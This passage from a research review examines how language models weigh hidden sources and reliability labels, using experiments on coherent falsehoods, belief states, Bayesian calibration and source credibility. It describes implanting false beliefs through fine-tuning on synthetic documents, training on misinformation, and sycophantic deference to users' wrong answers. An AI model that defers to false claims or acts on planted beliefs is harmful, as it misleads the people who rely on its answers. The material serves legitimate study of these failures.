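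The 12-point shift is in the direction the compression account predicts. But the account predicts a fall only to 50%, because both kinds of solution take the same amount of space to store, and nobody has explained why the share went lower. The two training sets also differ in other ways. Krestnikov reports the shift as a measurement and treats compression as one possible interpretation, which seems right.

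### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also trained networks on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with altered names. The random version replaces each name with any other of the same type, so Paris might become Kumamoto. The coherent version makes the same swap everywhere, so every France becomes Japan and every Paris becomes Tokyo.

On 2,000 pairs of new paragraphs, the networks gave the original a higher probability than a randomly altered version about 70% of the time, at every size from 3.5 to 86 million parameters. This score doesn't show a preference either way, although the first version presented it as a preference for truth in real text. A random replacement can be any of thousands of names, so a network that reproduced the frequencies would score close to 100%. The aggregate share doesn't help either, because even networks trained on unaltered Wikipedia scored 2–6% when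 they should score nearly 100%. The tiny probabilities of some 2,800 wrong names add up to far more than the probability of the right one.

The result for coherent swaps is easier to interpret because each paragraph has only one altered version. Pair accuracy was between 46% and 49%. On 25 paragraphs with a single altered name and completions of equal length, the correct name's share averaged 52% after training on coherent swaps, compared with about 71% for networks trained on unaltered text. This suggests that consistent swaps remove the preference for the original, although the sample is small.

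### A false group as common as the true one

In a theory of hidden source groups, a model's answer to a bare question depends on how much each group has written on the subject, not on which group is right. If one group's falsehoods are consistent, as common as the truth, and as easy to learn, training on prediction alone does little to favor the truth. The Dawid–Skene model has the same symmetry between true and false, and Krestnikov's 48.8% result is an example of it in a trained network.

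When the groups are not equally common, the network favors the larger one. Krestnikov varied the proportions in the corpus where each problem appears once and tested the smallest network. When 60% of solutions followed the coherent false rule, the network preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because there is only one false answer. A perfect predictor trained on the 60% mixture would give the false answer a probability of 60%, but would write it every time if it always chose the most probable answer.

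Under the persona hypothesis, truthful sources need some advantage besides being truthful. They could be more numerous, or the people who are wrong could be wrong in different ways. Both are probably true on many subjects, but perhaps neither is true of the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

Krestnikov's experiments concern only the answer a network gives without evidence about the source. Real prompts usually contain such evidence, but this doesn't make training favor truth. Each group is predictable once identified, so learning to imitate the false group improves a network's predictions as much as learning to imitate the true one.

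The experiments have other fairly severe limits. Even the largest networks are small by current standards, and those with more than a billion parameters were trained only on synthetic mathematics. A false mathematical rule can be as simple as the true one and apply to every problem, but few real misconceptions are like this. The experimenters also chose to make the true and false rules equally frequent, whereas most facts on the web don't compete with a single false claim that appears just as often.

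### Falsehoods that conflict with other text

One reply is that real falsehoods have to coexist with the rest of the training data. A false rule for differentiation gives wrong predictions in physics and engineering, so keeping it consistent means changing those subjects too. Krestnikov found a hint of this in the smallest network. Adding correct problems from related areas to the coherent corpus raised pair accuracy on derivatives from 35% to 56% when those problems made up a quarter of the data, but accuracy fell again when they made up half.

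In another experiment, each solution ended with a check, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. The check gives zero for a correct solution and an unpredictable number for one that uses the false rule. Pair accuracy rose to 71% in the smallest network and 61% at 86 million parameters, compared with 47% and 51% without checks. But pair accuracy covers the whole solution, including the check, so the false solution may have received a lower probability only because its last number is hard to predict, while the false answer itself was still just as likely as the correct one. In the first version, pair accuracy fell back to 44% when Krestnikov removed the check, though those networks had also trained without it.

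Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which had already learned a great deal, on 40,000 generated documents that consistently presented the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The model adopted most of the claims, using them in related tasks and defending them in debate. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the model gave a false claim before fine-tuning predicted fairly well how firmly the model would adopt it.

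So conflict with other knowledge weakens a consistent falsehood, at least when the model learns that knowledge first. But the same experiments show that it gives little protection against a plausible falsehood. Slocum and colleagues searched the internal activity of a smaller Llama model for any linear feature that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one for most claims, but not for false events dated after the model's original training data ended, or for three of five plausible false events dated earlier.

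When training texts conflict, models also favour what most of them say. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of invented people in which two sets of made-up newspapers contradicted each other. For some of these people, the training data also included biographies without a named source that supported one set or the other. When this support was evenly split, the model showed almost no preference between the two sets on people who appeared only in the newspapers. When the support was nine to one for the first set, the model preferred that set's claims about such people. It had learned to treat one set as more reliable, even though the people were invented and neither set's claims were true.

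Models trained on real misinformation can also retain a misleading claim without repeating the false detail that is easiest to check. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models kept stating that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated number. When Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately, models trained on the misleading wording made the claim about arrests even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. Checking only the number these models gave could therefore miss the effect of the false posts.

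## The planted variable: does a transformer hold a probability over its hidden source?

Krestnikov's prompts gave the network no clue about which group was writing. Ordinary text contains many clues, and Xie and colleagues' account predicts that a model combines them into a posterior over the possible sources. This prediction includes three claims: that the model's forecasts match those of an ideal Bayesian reader, that its internal activity encodes the posterior, so a researcher could read the probabilities from it, and that the model uses the encoded posterior to make its forecasts. Each claim could be true without the next. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues that correct posterior forecasts alone don't establish that a learner believes what it has learned or can put it to general use.

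### Belief states

A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal reader assigns to the possible hidden states behind a text, given the tokens read so far. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Two readers of this process can have different belief states and still make the same forecast for the next token. A reader who has seen nothing yet gives 0 and 1 even odds. A reader who has just seen 0 and then 1 gives the same odds, but knows that the random bit comes next and that a 0 must follow it.

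Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes of this kind and fitted a linear map from the networks' activity to the belief state. For a process with three hidden states, theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered that fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which text, the fractal disappeared.

Their best evidence comes from a process that emits two random bits and then a third determined by those two. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where R² is the share of variation accounted for) but only weakly matched those between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore encoded more than its next forecast. *Constrained belief updates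 explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks develop the same geometry, so it isn't unique to transformers.

Real text has several hidden properties at once, such as its author, subject and mood. In the follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained network used about 10. Networks started with separate tracking even when it made their forecasts worse, and added dimensions only later.

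Tracking the hidden properties separately would help with the careful-sounding but inaccurate source described earlier. But it also discards correlations between those properties, and a reader needs the correlation between style and accuracy to judge one from the other.

### A hidden variable inside ordinary prose

All of those networks read artificial symbols. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable in English. A teacher model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea steered the teacher by adding one of eight directions to its internal activity. For these directions, Jerpelea chose existing features of the teacher that were meant to be unrelated to one another and hard to spot in the text.

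The hidden variable is whichever of the eight directions is active. Jerpelea arranged the directions in a ring. At each token the variable stays the same with probability 95% and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring directions, so an average stay lasts 20 tokens. A student transformer with 110 million parameters then trained on the text from scratch, without access to the teacher or the variable.

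The standard of comparison is an ideal observer, which has the ring's transition probabilities $T_{ij}$ and the probability $P_j(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ that the teacher would write token $x_t$ under direction $j$. Its probability that direction $j$ is active at token $t$ is

$$b_t(j)\;\propto\;P_j(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

The sum carries the old probabilities one step around the ring. The factor in front reweights them by how likely the new token was under each direction. If the variable never moved, this would be the same Bayes' rule update as in the *Federalist* problem.

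Jerpelea estimates that each token carries only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the variable, or one to two nats over an average stay in one direction. Identifying one of eight equally likely directions takes ln 8, or 2.08 nats, which helps explain why even the ideal observer is right for only 76.2% of tokens. An ordinary author is easier to infer in this respect, because the same person usually writes the whole document and the evidence keeps accumulating.

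A linear readout from the student's best layer accounted for about half the variation in the observer's probabilities (R² = 0.49). It identified the right direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Unlike the observer, the student did not have the teacher's exact probabilities.

### What the two control students show

Jerpelea trained two more students to test how much of that score reflects Bayesian updating. One was trained on text from the same teacher without steering. Its R² was low, but it still identified the active direction more often than chance because the eight directions are ordinary features of language.

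The other control student was trained on text steered along the same eight directions with the same 95% persistence, but at each switch the variable could jump to any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn. This student still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the ring documents.

It scored so well because enough tokens under one direction identify that direction by themselves. The ideal observer's probability for that direction approaches 100% wherever the variable was before, so a network can come close to it by identifying the current direction and treating it as likely to persist. The ring matters mainly just after a switch, when it narrows seven candidates to two and lowers the evidence needed to choose between them from 1.95 nats to 0.69.

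Jerpelea attributed the remaining difference of 0.08 to the ring, and tested this on the part of each document before the first switch, where the ring has no earlier state to act on. The two students' scores matched there. This result is good evidence for the explanation, but it also means that most of the 0.49 comes from recognising a persistent influence on the text. A running average of recent clues might do nearly as well.

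The student did learn which directions were neighbours. Jerpelea averaged its activity for each direction, using only tokens before the first switch, and fitted a circle to the eight averages. With the directions in their true order, the circle explained 38% of the variation between the averages, more than with any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In both controls, the true order did not stand out.

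Jerpelea didn't intervene on the student network's activity, so the experiment gives evidence about whether a network encodes a posterior, but not about whether it uses one. The planted variable is also only a slant in the wording, unrelated to whether claims are true.

### Forecasts against an exact posterior

A transformer's forecasts are easiest to compare with an ideal reader's on tasks where the right probabilities can be computed exactly. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave a small transformer sequences that each followed a new one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, too many to memorise. The uncertainty of the transformer's forecasts differed from the ideal reader's by 0.003 bits on average.

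In another task, every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model and began with a description of it. The transformer's error was below 0.0001 bits at the trained length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. A variant without attention in its top two layers did well at 20 steps but was off by 1.79 bits at 50, so a model can closely match the ideal at the trained length and still fail on longer texts. An LSTM matched the ideal on the fixed mappings but not on the hidden Markov models, where the hidden state keeps changing. If a document's source stays the same throughout, the simpler skill of inferring something fixed may be enough.

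Inferring a source group is harder, because the reader has to work out what kind of source is writing as well as which one. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested this with two kinds of rule on the numbers 0 to 15. Half the sequences add a constant to each number, wrapping around at 16, and half follow an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The first pair of numbers fits both kinds equally well. A second pair with the same shift is certain under the first kind and has probability 1/15 under the second, so the odds become 15 to 1 in favor of the constant. A third such pair raises them to 210 to 1.

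A small transformer followed these odds closely when each symbol always stood for the same number. When the symbols changed meaning in every sequence, with a key at the start, the error was 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger only reduced it to 1.17. A separate network learned to read the key perfectly, but training failed at the step from reading the key to doing the addition. A reader who can't check claims faces a similar obstacle in judging reliability.

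Dalal and colleagues also tested five commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this version, half the functions swapped numbers in pairs, so if 3 became 9, then 9 became 3. All five models grew more certain as evidence accumulated. But even GPT-4o, one of the closest to the ideal, had an error about 55 times that of the small network trained for the task. GPT-4o's probability for the pairing rule was off by 0.18 on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was off by 0.50.

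That gap is hard to interpret. Dalal and colleagues warn that they had to estimate the commercial models' probabilities from coarse data. The reference calculation also gives pairing a prior probability of 50%, although the prompts stated that the function was one-to-one and didn't mention pairing. After two new pairs and one confirmed swap, the reference probability rises to 95%. A reader who also followed Bayes' rule but started at 1% would reach 15%, and would look badly calibrated by this measure.

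### Order and drift

Some tests avoid the need to specify a prior. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its probability is the same in every order:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n)})\quad\text{for every reordering }\sigma$$

If a source's claims are independent given its reliability, a Bayesian reader's probability for a list of them can't depend on their order. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that any infinite exchangeable sequence, meaning one whose probabilities don't depend on order, has the same probabilities as one generated by drawing a hidden quantity and then drawing each observation independently given it. A model with exchangeable forecasts therefore predicts as if it were averaging over a hidden source. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states that the theorem applies to a transformer only if its own probabilities are exchangeable.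 Xie and colleagues' smallest transformer failed this condition because its accuracy depended on the order of the examples.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property: a model's average forecast shouldn't drift as it samples its own continuations. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, write it as

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k\ge1$$

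Suppose a reader considers every reliability equally likely at first, and three of a source's four claims turn out true. The reader's probability that the next claim is true is then 2/3. If the reader imagines that claim, it is true with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast for the following claim to 5/7, and false with probability 1/3, which lowers the forecast to 4/7. The average forecast is still 2/3. If a model's forecast instead goes to 80% after an imagined true claim and 60% after an imagined false one, its average rises to 73%, although the model has learned nothing about the source. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

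They tested six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, on simulated data. Given 50 flips of a biased coin, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. On numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also became certain more slowly than a Bayesian would as the data grew.

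Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. That is right as a claim about exact inference, but small errors compound over a long continuation. A model that makes an error at 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, which is why they kept most of their tests short. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3.

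A model can also fail both tests and still be Bayesian, if it assumes the source can change. The forecasts of Jerpelea's ideal observer drift as the hidden variable moves around the ring. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand random numbers averaging 300, followed by numbers averaging 700. The centre of its forecasts quickly moved to the new average. A reader certain that the source was fixed would still estimate the average at about 336 after a hundred of the new numbers. Quick adjustment is sensible for ordinary text, where a quotation can change the speaker mid-sentence.

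Passing the exchangeability test proves little on its own, because a model that gives every claim a 50% chance of being true, whatever it has read, would also pass.

More recent work applies both ideas to other data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shuffles the earlier trials of psychology experiments 50 times and measures how much a model's predictions vary. Trial order doesn't matter in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, and models fine-tuned on human choices gave nearly the same predictions in every order. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property over a model's successive answers to a single question, which extends the test to questions where exchangeability can't be assumed.

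### When departing from the training prior helps

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied how many hidden rules a transformer was trained on. Each rule was a list of eight weights for predicting a number from eight inputs, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples of one rule. They compared the transformer with the memorizing predictor, which is limited to the training rules, and the generalizing predictor, which allows for any rule.

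With up to about 64 training rules, the network behaved like the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards the generalizing predictor. Further training data brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and closer to the generalizing predictor above it. Above the threshold, the network no longer matched the best solution to its training problem. Its training loss was slightly higher as a result, but it did much better on new rules.

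Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian relative to the training distribution, but it is very close to Bayesian inference with a broader prior. A model would need such a prior to handle the earlier example of an unfamiliar source that is right 75% of the time. Web text contains a vast number of authors, which favours the broad prior, but it may contain far fewer combinations of style and accuracy.

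### From encoding to use

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) provides the clearest case of a network barely relying on information that it encodes. The study looked for traces of Bayesian updating in open language models. Its prompts labelled words as positive or negative, and the researchers calculated how certain an ideal reader would be after different numbers of examples. In most of the models, a single direction in the last layer tracked this certainty, but in DeepSeek-V2-Lite the correlation was close to zero.

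The researchers then removed the corresponding direction from five layers of Pythia-410M. Its correlation with the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the match between the model's forecasts and the ideal reader's changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction slightly improved the match. The direction seems to be a by-product of the inference, or one of several copies. The same could be true of Jerpelea's readout.

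Sarfati and colleagues found a closer link between encoding and output. As the average of the numbers in the prompt varied, Llama's internal activity moved along a curve. When they pushed the activity along that curve, the forecasts shifted to the intended average and kept roughly the right spread. Pushing it in a straight line also shifted the average, but made the forecasts much too spread out. This is causal evidence that the encoded estimate affects what the model predicts. But they intervened at the last layer, one step from the output, so the result is only weak evidence about whether earlier layers use the estimate to weigh new evidence.

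Another approach looks for the effects of a belief across many decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision such as whether to test a patient or accept a bet. For each case, they inferred a single number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of held-out answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

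So capable models act as if one degree of belief guides both what they state and what they choose, as a theory of honesty requires. The method uses only outputs, though, so it can't show that one internal quantity produces them. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs changed appreciably while a model reasoned, so a probability read from its activity at the end of the prompt may differ from the one that guides its final answer.

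## Reliability labels: how models weigh sources in training and in prompts

Text often comes with a label that gives evidence about its reliability, such as a byline, a web address or a note that the source is usually right. With a label, the reader doesn't have to infer the source from style and claims, but still has to learn how well the label predicts reliability. Language models can learn this in training, where a label may affect how much they learn from a document, and in a prompt, where it may affect how much they rely on a claim.

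### Random tags in training

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) used random six-character strings as reliability labels. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on questions and answers about famous people, with a made-up alias in place of each name. Other training texts, called definitions, gave a label, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Definitions with one label always agreed with the answers (if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen"), while those with the other label never did. Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model had to connect them across the training data.

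In a second stage, the model trained on tagged definitions of new aliases, without any questions about them. Nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, and its training loss was essentially the same for both. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers followed the definition more often if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small on questions like those in the first stage and larger on the question "What is the name of xyz?". They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag in the second.

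The effect grew with the accuracy of the tags. When the reliable tag was right only half the time, the tags made no difference. At 95%, the model absorbed reliable-tagged definitions that contradicted the answers more than unreliable-tagged definitions that agreed with them. An ideal reader would do the opposite, because a few answers that are false of Socrates rule Socrates out, whatever the tag.

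The effect also depended on model size, becoming noticeable at about a billion parameters. This is partly because a model must have learned where Socrates lived to detect that an answer doesn't fit him. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a weak version of the effect in a much smaller network that they trained from scratch on a toy task with numbers.

When new definitions carried a tag the model had never seen, it answered the name question better than it did for the reliable tag. An ideal reader who had seen one source that was always right and one that was always wrong would trust a new source less than the first and more than the second. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unseen one. Perhaps the first stage taught the model to discount the unreliable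 tag more than it taught it to trust the reliable one.

### How a tag can change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation is gradient alignment. A gradient is the direction in which one training step changes the network's weights. If the gradients for a definition and for a question about the same alias point the same way, a training step on the definition also improves the answer to the question. The researchers compared these gradients for the second-stage aliases before the model had trained on them, and found that definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with the questions.

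The first stage may produce this difference because training in small batches tends to favour weights at which the gradients of different batches agree. Such agreement helps with the questions for the reliable tag but leads to wrong answers for the unreliable tag. Consistent with this account, the effect weakened as the batches grew and practically vanished when each step used the whole training set. But this is weak evidence, because the model also did worse at everything with large batches.

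A Bayesian reader tracks a claim and its source separately, so it can withdraw belief from the claim if the source later turns out to be poor. In these experiments, the tag had its effect during training and didn't appear in the later question. With the standard word order, a linear probe couldn't tell from the model's activity which tag an alias had carried. If a model keeps no record of where it learned a claim, later information about the source can't correct its belief without more training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the prompt instead, the model used them but showed no implicit meta-learning.

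In this design, the model learns to give a source more weight when it agrees with the rest of the training data. LLaMA-2-7B learned to favour the invented newspapers for the same reason, and in both cases the sources could agree with the data without being true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested only toy data. They mention a related finding by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that adding a fixed string to useful training documents helps a model answer questions about them, although that study defined "useful" by how often the documents' subjects came up.

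### Sycophancy as trust in a source

Unlike a model that continues a document, a chatbot has to answer in its own voice, treating the claims of sources in its prompt only as evidence. Its task is like that of the analyst in the Dawid–Skene model, who weights each source's vote by its reliability and adds up the votes.

The user is one of those sources. Researchers usually explain sycophancy, a model's deference to a user's false belief, as a result of training on human approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of it comes from a more general tendency to revise answers when the prompt asserts something new. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a plausible wrong option was right, and varied who made the claim. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's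 Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy on earlier questions rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. The user's approval seemed to matter little, since the user's false belief influenced the models about as much when only an independent grader would see the answer as when the user would.

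But an unsupported claim influenced models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so some of the effect is specific to the user.

In another comparison, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had initially got wrong, each with a claim in favour of the right answer, so that these made up half the total. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. A credible source therefore multiplied the odds of adoption by 1.4 for Opus 5 and by about 14 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 is much less sycophantic, but it also distinguishes much less between a user and an expert. Sonnet 5 must have accepted the credible source's wrong answer on at least 96% of the questions it had initially got right to reach 98% overall.

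Measures against sycophancy had a similar side effect. When system prompts warned only about the user, the frontier models became less likely to follow credible sources as well as the user, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87). In open models, Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, which also weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources but left their other abilities largely intact. A model may therefore score low on sycophancy only because it resists changing its answers, even when a reliable source corrects it.

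### What a hint is worth

How far should a model move? Suppose a question has four options, and a source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The source names option X. If X is correct, the source had probability $r$ of naming it, and if another option is correct, it had probability $(1-r)/3$. By Bayes' rule, the odds on X are multiplied by the ratio of the two, so the log-odds change by

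$$\ln\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The change is zero at $r=25\%$, because a source with that reliability does no better than chance. For a given $r$, the change is the same for every question, however confident the reader was before. The reader should also keep the relative odds of the other three options the same.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared this benchmark with the behaviour of two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The prompt stated how often an independent predictor was right, explained that it otherwise chose at random among the wrong options, and gave its prediction. The researchers sampled hundreds of answers to each question with and without the hint. These are the average changes in the log-odds of the hinted option, in nats:

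| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |

Both models moved towards the hint even when the prompt stated that the predictor was always wrong. At a stated accuracy of 95%, Qwen's value is almost exactly right, so a test that used only reliable sources would have made it look well calibrated. As the stated accuracy increases from 5% to 95%, the correct value rises by 5.89 nats, while Qwen's rises by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

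Ordinary hints had no stated accuracy, but we can calculate what accuracy would justify their effect. "My dog thinks the answer is" moved Qwen by 2.40 nats, which would be the right amount for a source that is correct 79% of the time. A professor's hint moved it by 3.86 nats, which corresponds to an accuracy of 94%. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved both models 0.44 nats towards the suggested option.

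The models could move away from an option when a professor said it was *not* the answer (by 3.1 nats in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma), but they apparently failed to treat a low stated accuracy as evidence against the option. Their answers did have the form that Bayes' rule requires, with the hinted option gaining probability and the others roughly keeping their proportions. Guo and colleagues suggest that training which rewards a model for following hints could produce this pattern. In a small synthetic network, rewarding all hints equally gave an uninformative source substantial influence. The researchers had no access to the training of Qwen or Gemma, so this is only a possible explanation, and much larger models may behave differently. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested do respond to stated accuracy, but adoption rates don't show whether they respond by the right amount.

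The right amount also depends on how a source's errors are distributed. Take a question with ten options. A model gives its own answer a probability of 95% and the most tempting wrong option 4%, and a source that is right 90% of the time names the tempting option. If the source's errors scatter evenly over the nine wrong options, the odds are

$$\frac{0.04\times0.9}{0.95\times0.1/9}\approx3.4$$

in favour of the source's option, and the model ought to switch. If the source's errors always land on the tempting option, we lose the division by nine, and the odds are 2.6 to 1 in favour of the model's own answer. Shapira and colleagues deliberately chose the wrong option that another model found most plausible. A reader who expects experts to share popular mistakes has good reason to resist there, while one who expects their errors to scatter should often give way. Their results can't show which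 of the four models was closest to the ideal.

### Trust in kinds of source

Most real sources have no stated accuracy, so a model has to rely on what it has learned about them or about similar sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied the second case in *Whose Facts Win?*, using invented sources and facts. They gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, building or event, and measured how the models' probabilities changed when each table was attributed to a named source.

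The models mostly ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Since none of these sources existed, the models must have relied on the type of source. This is a simple case of a source group, in which an invented newspaper benefits from the standing of newspapers in general. The ranking does not necessarily track accuracy. All the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

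Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse models' preference for the more credible one. In the Dawid–Skene model, a second vote counts only if it is independent of the first, so repetition should add nothing. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce the repetition bias by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually gave answers that matched their behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, though, the model clearly stated one preference and acted on the opposite one.

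### Judging a source without using the judgement

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with real news sites in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. In their benchmark, Learn2Discern, they ask a model a question with a numerical answer, tell it that a certain site gave a different figure, and ask again. The 132 sites vary in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers took from a composite of existing ratings. They tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.

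The models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. When two sites made the same kind of claim about the same question, a model moved further for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time. Updates had a rank correlation of 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity. Larger and newer models were better at recognising claims that would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at using the source.

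A model could fail here because it misjudges the sites, or because it judges them well enough but ignores its own judgment. To separate these, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before updating. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' actual scores. The size of the updates had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, and only 0.09 with the actual scores. Both failures matter, since the updates only partly followed the ratings, and even updates that followed them perfectly would have had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the actual scores.

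Models don't reliably ignore an untrustworthy source, even when explicitly told to. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, gave models two documents to summarise and told them to ignore the untrustworthy one. When a Reddit post accompanied a text from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* or *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the post influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3.

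Models can also fail to use their ability to judge content when they weigh sources. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In one version, a source backed its claim with a margin of error more than 50 times too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they found the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, impossible statistics of this and other kinds added about 74% as much to a source's influence as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the margin in 29% of its written reasoning but still endorsed the source in about half of those cases.

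Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts that told the models to check the statistics. When these prompts reduced trust in the impossible figures, they also reduced trust in valid ones. In two open models, a probe could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the claim stood alone, but was close to chance when the claim appeared among other sources. In that setting, the models may have failed to judge whether the statistics were valid, rather than forming a judgement and ignoring it.

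### Reliability from a record of answers

A model given reliability labels doesn't have to infer how much to trust a source, which is the inference that the theory of hidden sources is about. A direct test of that inference would give the model a source's past claims, without labels or correct answers, and check whether it trusts the source to the right degree. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. A model sees five earlier questions with the answers of several named peers, but not the correct answers. It then gets a new question with the same peers' answers.

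The researchers began with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and trained two small models to answer the new question correctly. Accuracy improved in most settings, but the models could have been judging the new answers on their merits. The researchers therefore swapped the peers' roles at test time, so that the previously reliable one gave the wrong answer. A model that trusted the peers' records would now do badly. The change in the small models' accuracy ranged from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 8, so they had learned very little from the records.

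Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first read only the record and wrote a profile of each peer, then answered the new question using the profiles instead of the record. Training one of the small models with a reward for naming the reliable peer raised its score on coding questions from 76% to 89% when it saw only the peers' answers. Frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time without extra training. When the researchers swapped the peers after this two-step procedure, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%, which is good evidence that it was acting on the record.

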